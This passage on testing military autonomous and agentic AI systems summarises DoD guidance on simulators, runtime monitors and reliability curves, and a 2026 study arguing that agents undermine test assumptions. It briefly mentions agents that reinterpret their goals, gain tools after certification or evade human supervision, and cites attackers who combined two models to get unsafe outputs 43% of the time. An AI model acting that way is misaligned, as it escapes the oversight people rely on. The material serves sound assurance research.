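The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems offers more help when θ is unknown. It recommends simulators that represent uncertainty and variability, run the system's actual software where practical, and belong to the government, so that testers don't depend on the developer's. Testers should check these simulators against physical tests and use them to complement live testing, not replace it.

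It also recommends runtime assurance, in which an onboard monitor watches the system during a mission and can override it, for example by bringing it to a safe stop. If the monitor has been validated, certification can require weaker evidence about the rest of the system, because testers mainly have to show that it stays within defined risk limits.

A monitor could help when the valley's θ is below the tested range, but only if it detects danger in time. If the supply robot gets stuck at its first failed crossing, a monitor that counts failures would detect the danger too late. The monitor would have to predict failure from a signal such as wheel slip, and the tester may be as unsure how slip relates to failure as she is about θ. The Department describes defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time as a significant challenge.

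To quantify risk, the Department suggests counting events such as major failures, losses of control and incorrect decisions, then fitting a curve to show how the system improves over time. It warns that most models of this kind don't account for environmental changes, which can make the curve misleading. Suppose the robot's success rate rises from 70% to 80% to 88% over three months. Extrapolating the trend gives more than 90% in the fourth month. But if the valley was drying out, the software may not have improved, and the success rate will fall again when it rains. A tester could reduce the problem by plotting a separate curve for each ground condition.

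The guidebook's advice on automatic domain randomization comes closest to addressing unknown environment parameters. Testers choose quantities such as lighting, weather, terrain and sensor noise, set a range for each, and let software generate varied scenarios. This is a sweep with randomly drawn settings. The Department says setting realistic ranges takes expert knowledge, and warns that unintended bias in the random draws can distort the results. A tester who follows this advice still needs one of the methods described earlier to estimate θ in a particular valley, or to decide how much to weight each part of the range.

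### Agents that change after the test

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, ask whether established tests can support claims about AI agents that help commanders plan and direct operations. These agents pursue goals over many steps, use software tools, keep memories and pass tasks to other agents. Richard and colleagues extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly from the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO. They identified eight assumptions behind these practices and argue that agents weaken all of them:

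| Assumption | How agents weaken it |
|---|---|
| Testers can bound the system's behaviour in advance | It puts together its own sequences of actions |
| Testers can specify its inputs | It chooses which sources to consult as it runs |
| Its connections to tools and platforms are fixed | It may gain tools or further agents after certification |
| Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | A small early difference can change every later step |
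| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Its memory can change its behaviour without a new software version |
| Its objective stays fixed | It may reorder or reinterpret its goals |
| Tests of the parts predict the behaviour of the whole | Each agent's output becomes another agent's input |
| A human operator can supervise it | It can be hard to understand and leave little time to intervene |

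They argue that the weak point is the reasoning from the evidence to a claim about the system in use. A test result can be accurate and still give little reason to expect the same behaviour later. For example, the supply robot that abandons route A after its first failure gradually does worse on good ground, even though neither the ground nor the software version changes. If the tester resets the robot's memory before every trial, her success curve describes only first missions.

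Tests of individual agents can be equally misleading about how a group behaves. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which two models each complied with less than 3% of harmful requests when attacked alone, but an attacker who combined them obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time.

They conclude that the documented methods can't support broad claims about such systems, but could support some narrower ones if the methods mature. Testers could claim that an agent is suitable for one role under stated conditions. They could judge the agent's whole sequence of actions, to catch dangerous steps even when the final answer is good. They could also have software check the most serious actions against fixed rules before the agent carries them out, and measure how much the agent's behaviour varies between runs that start with the same model, tools and memory.

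That last measurement affects the others, because a tester can't detect an effect smaller than the variation between runs. Richard and colleagues cite a review of ten recent methods for coordinating agents, seven of which had reported effects smaller than that variation.

Some of the evidence can come only from use. Richard and colleagues describe the option of keeping a frozen copy of the certified agent and periodically running it on a sample of real mission inputs. If the copy behaves differently from the agent in service, accumulated memory may be the cause, and the difference could trigger a new round of approval. Richard and colleagues would also give evidence an expiry date and make a named party responsible for the remaining uncertainty. This resembles the staged certification described earlier, except that an agent may need recertifying even when neither its use nor its environment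 has changed.

Richard and colleagues acknowledge important limits to their analysis. They did no empirical testing and mostly inferred the weaknesses by comparing agents' properties with descriptions of test methods. They used public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems. They identified human supervision as a weak assumption but didn't assess how to restore it. Several of the methods they propose come from other fields and haven't been tested in command and control.

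A tester could check directly whether sweep results go out of date. She could run a sweep, use the agent on ordinary missions for a month, and then repeat the sweep with the same software version. If she also ran the sweep on a copy with its memory reset, she could tell whether any change came from the agent's memory or from the test conditions.
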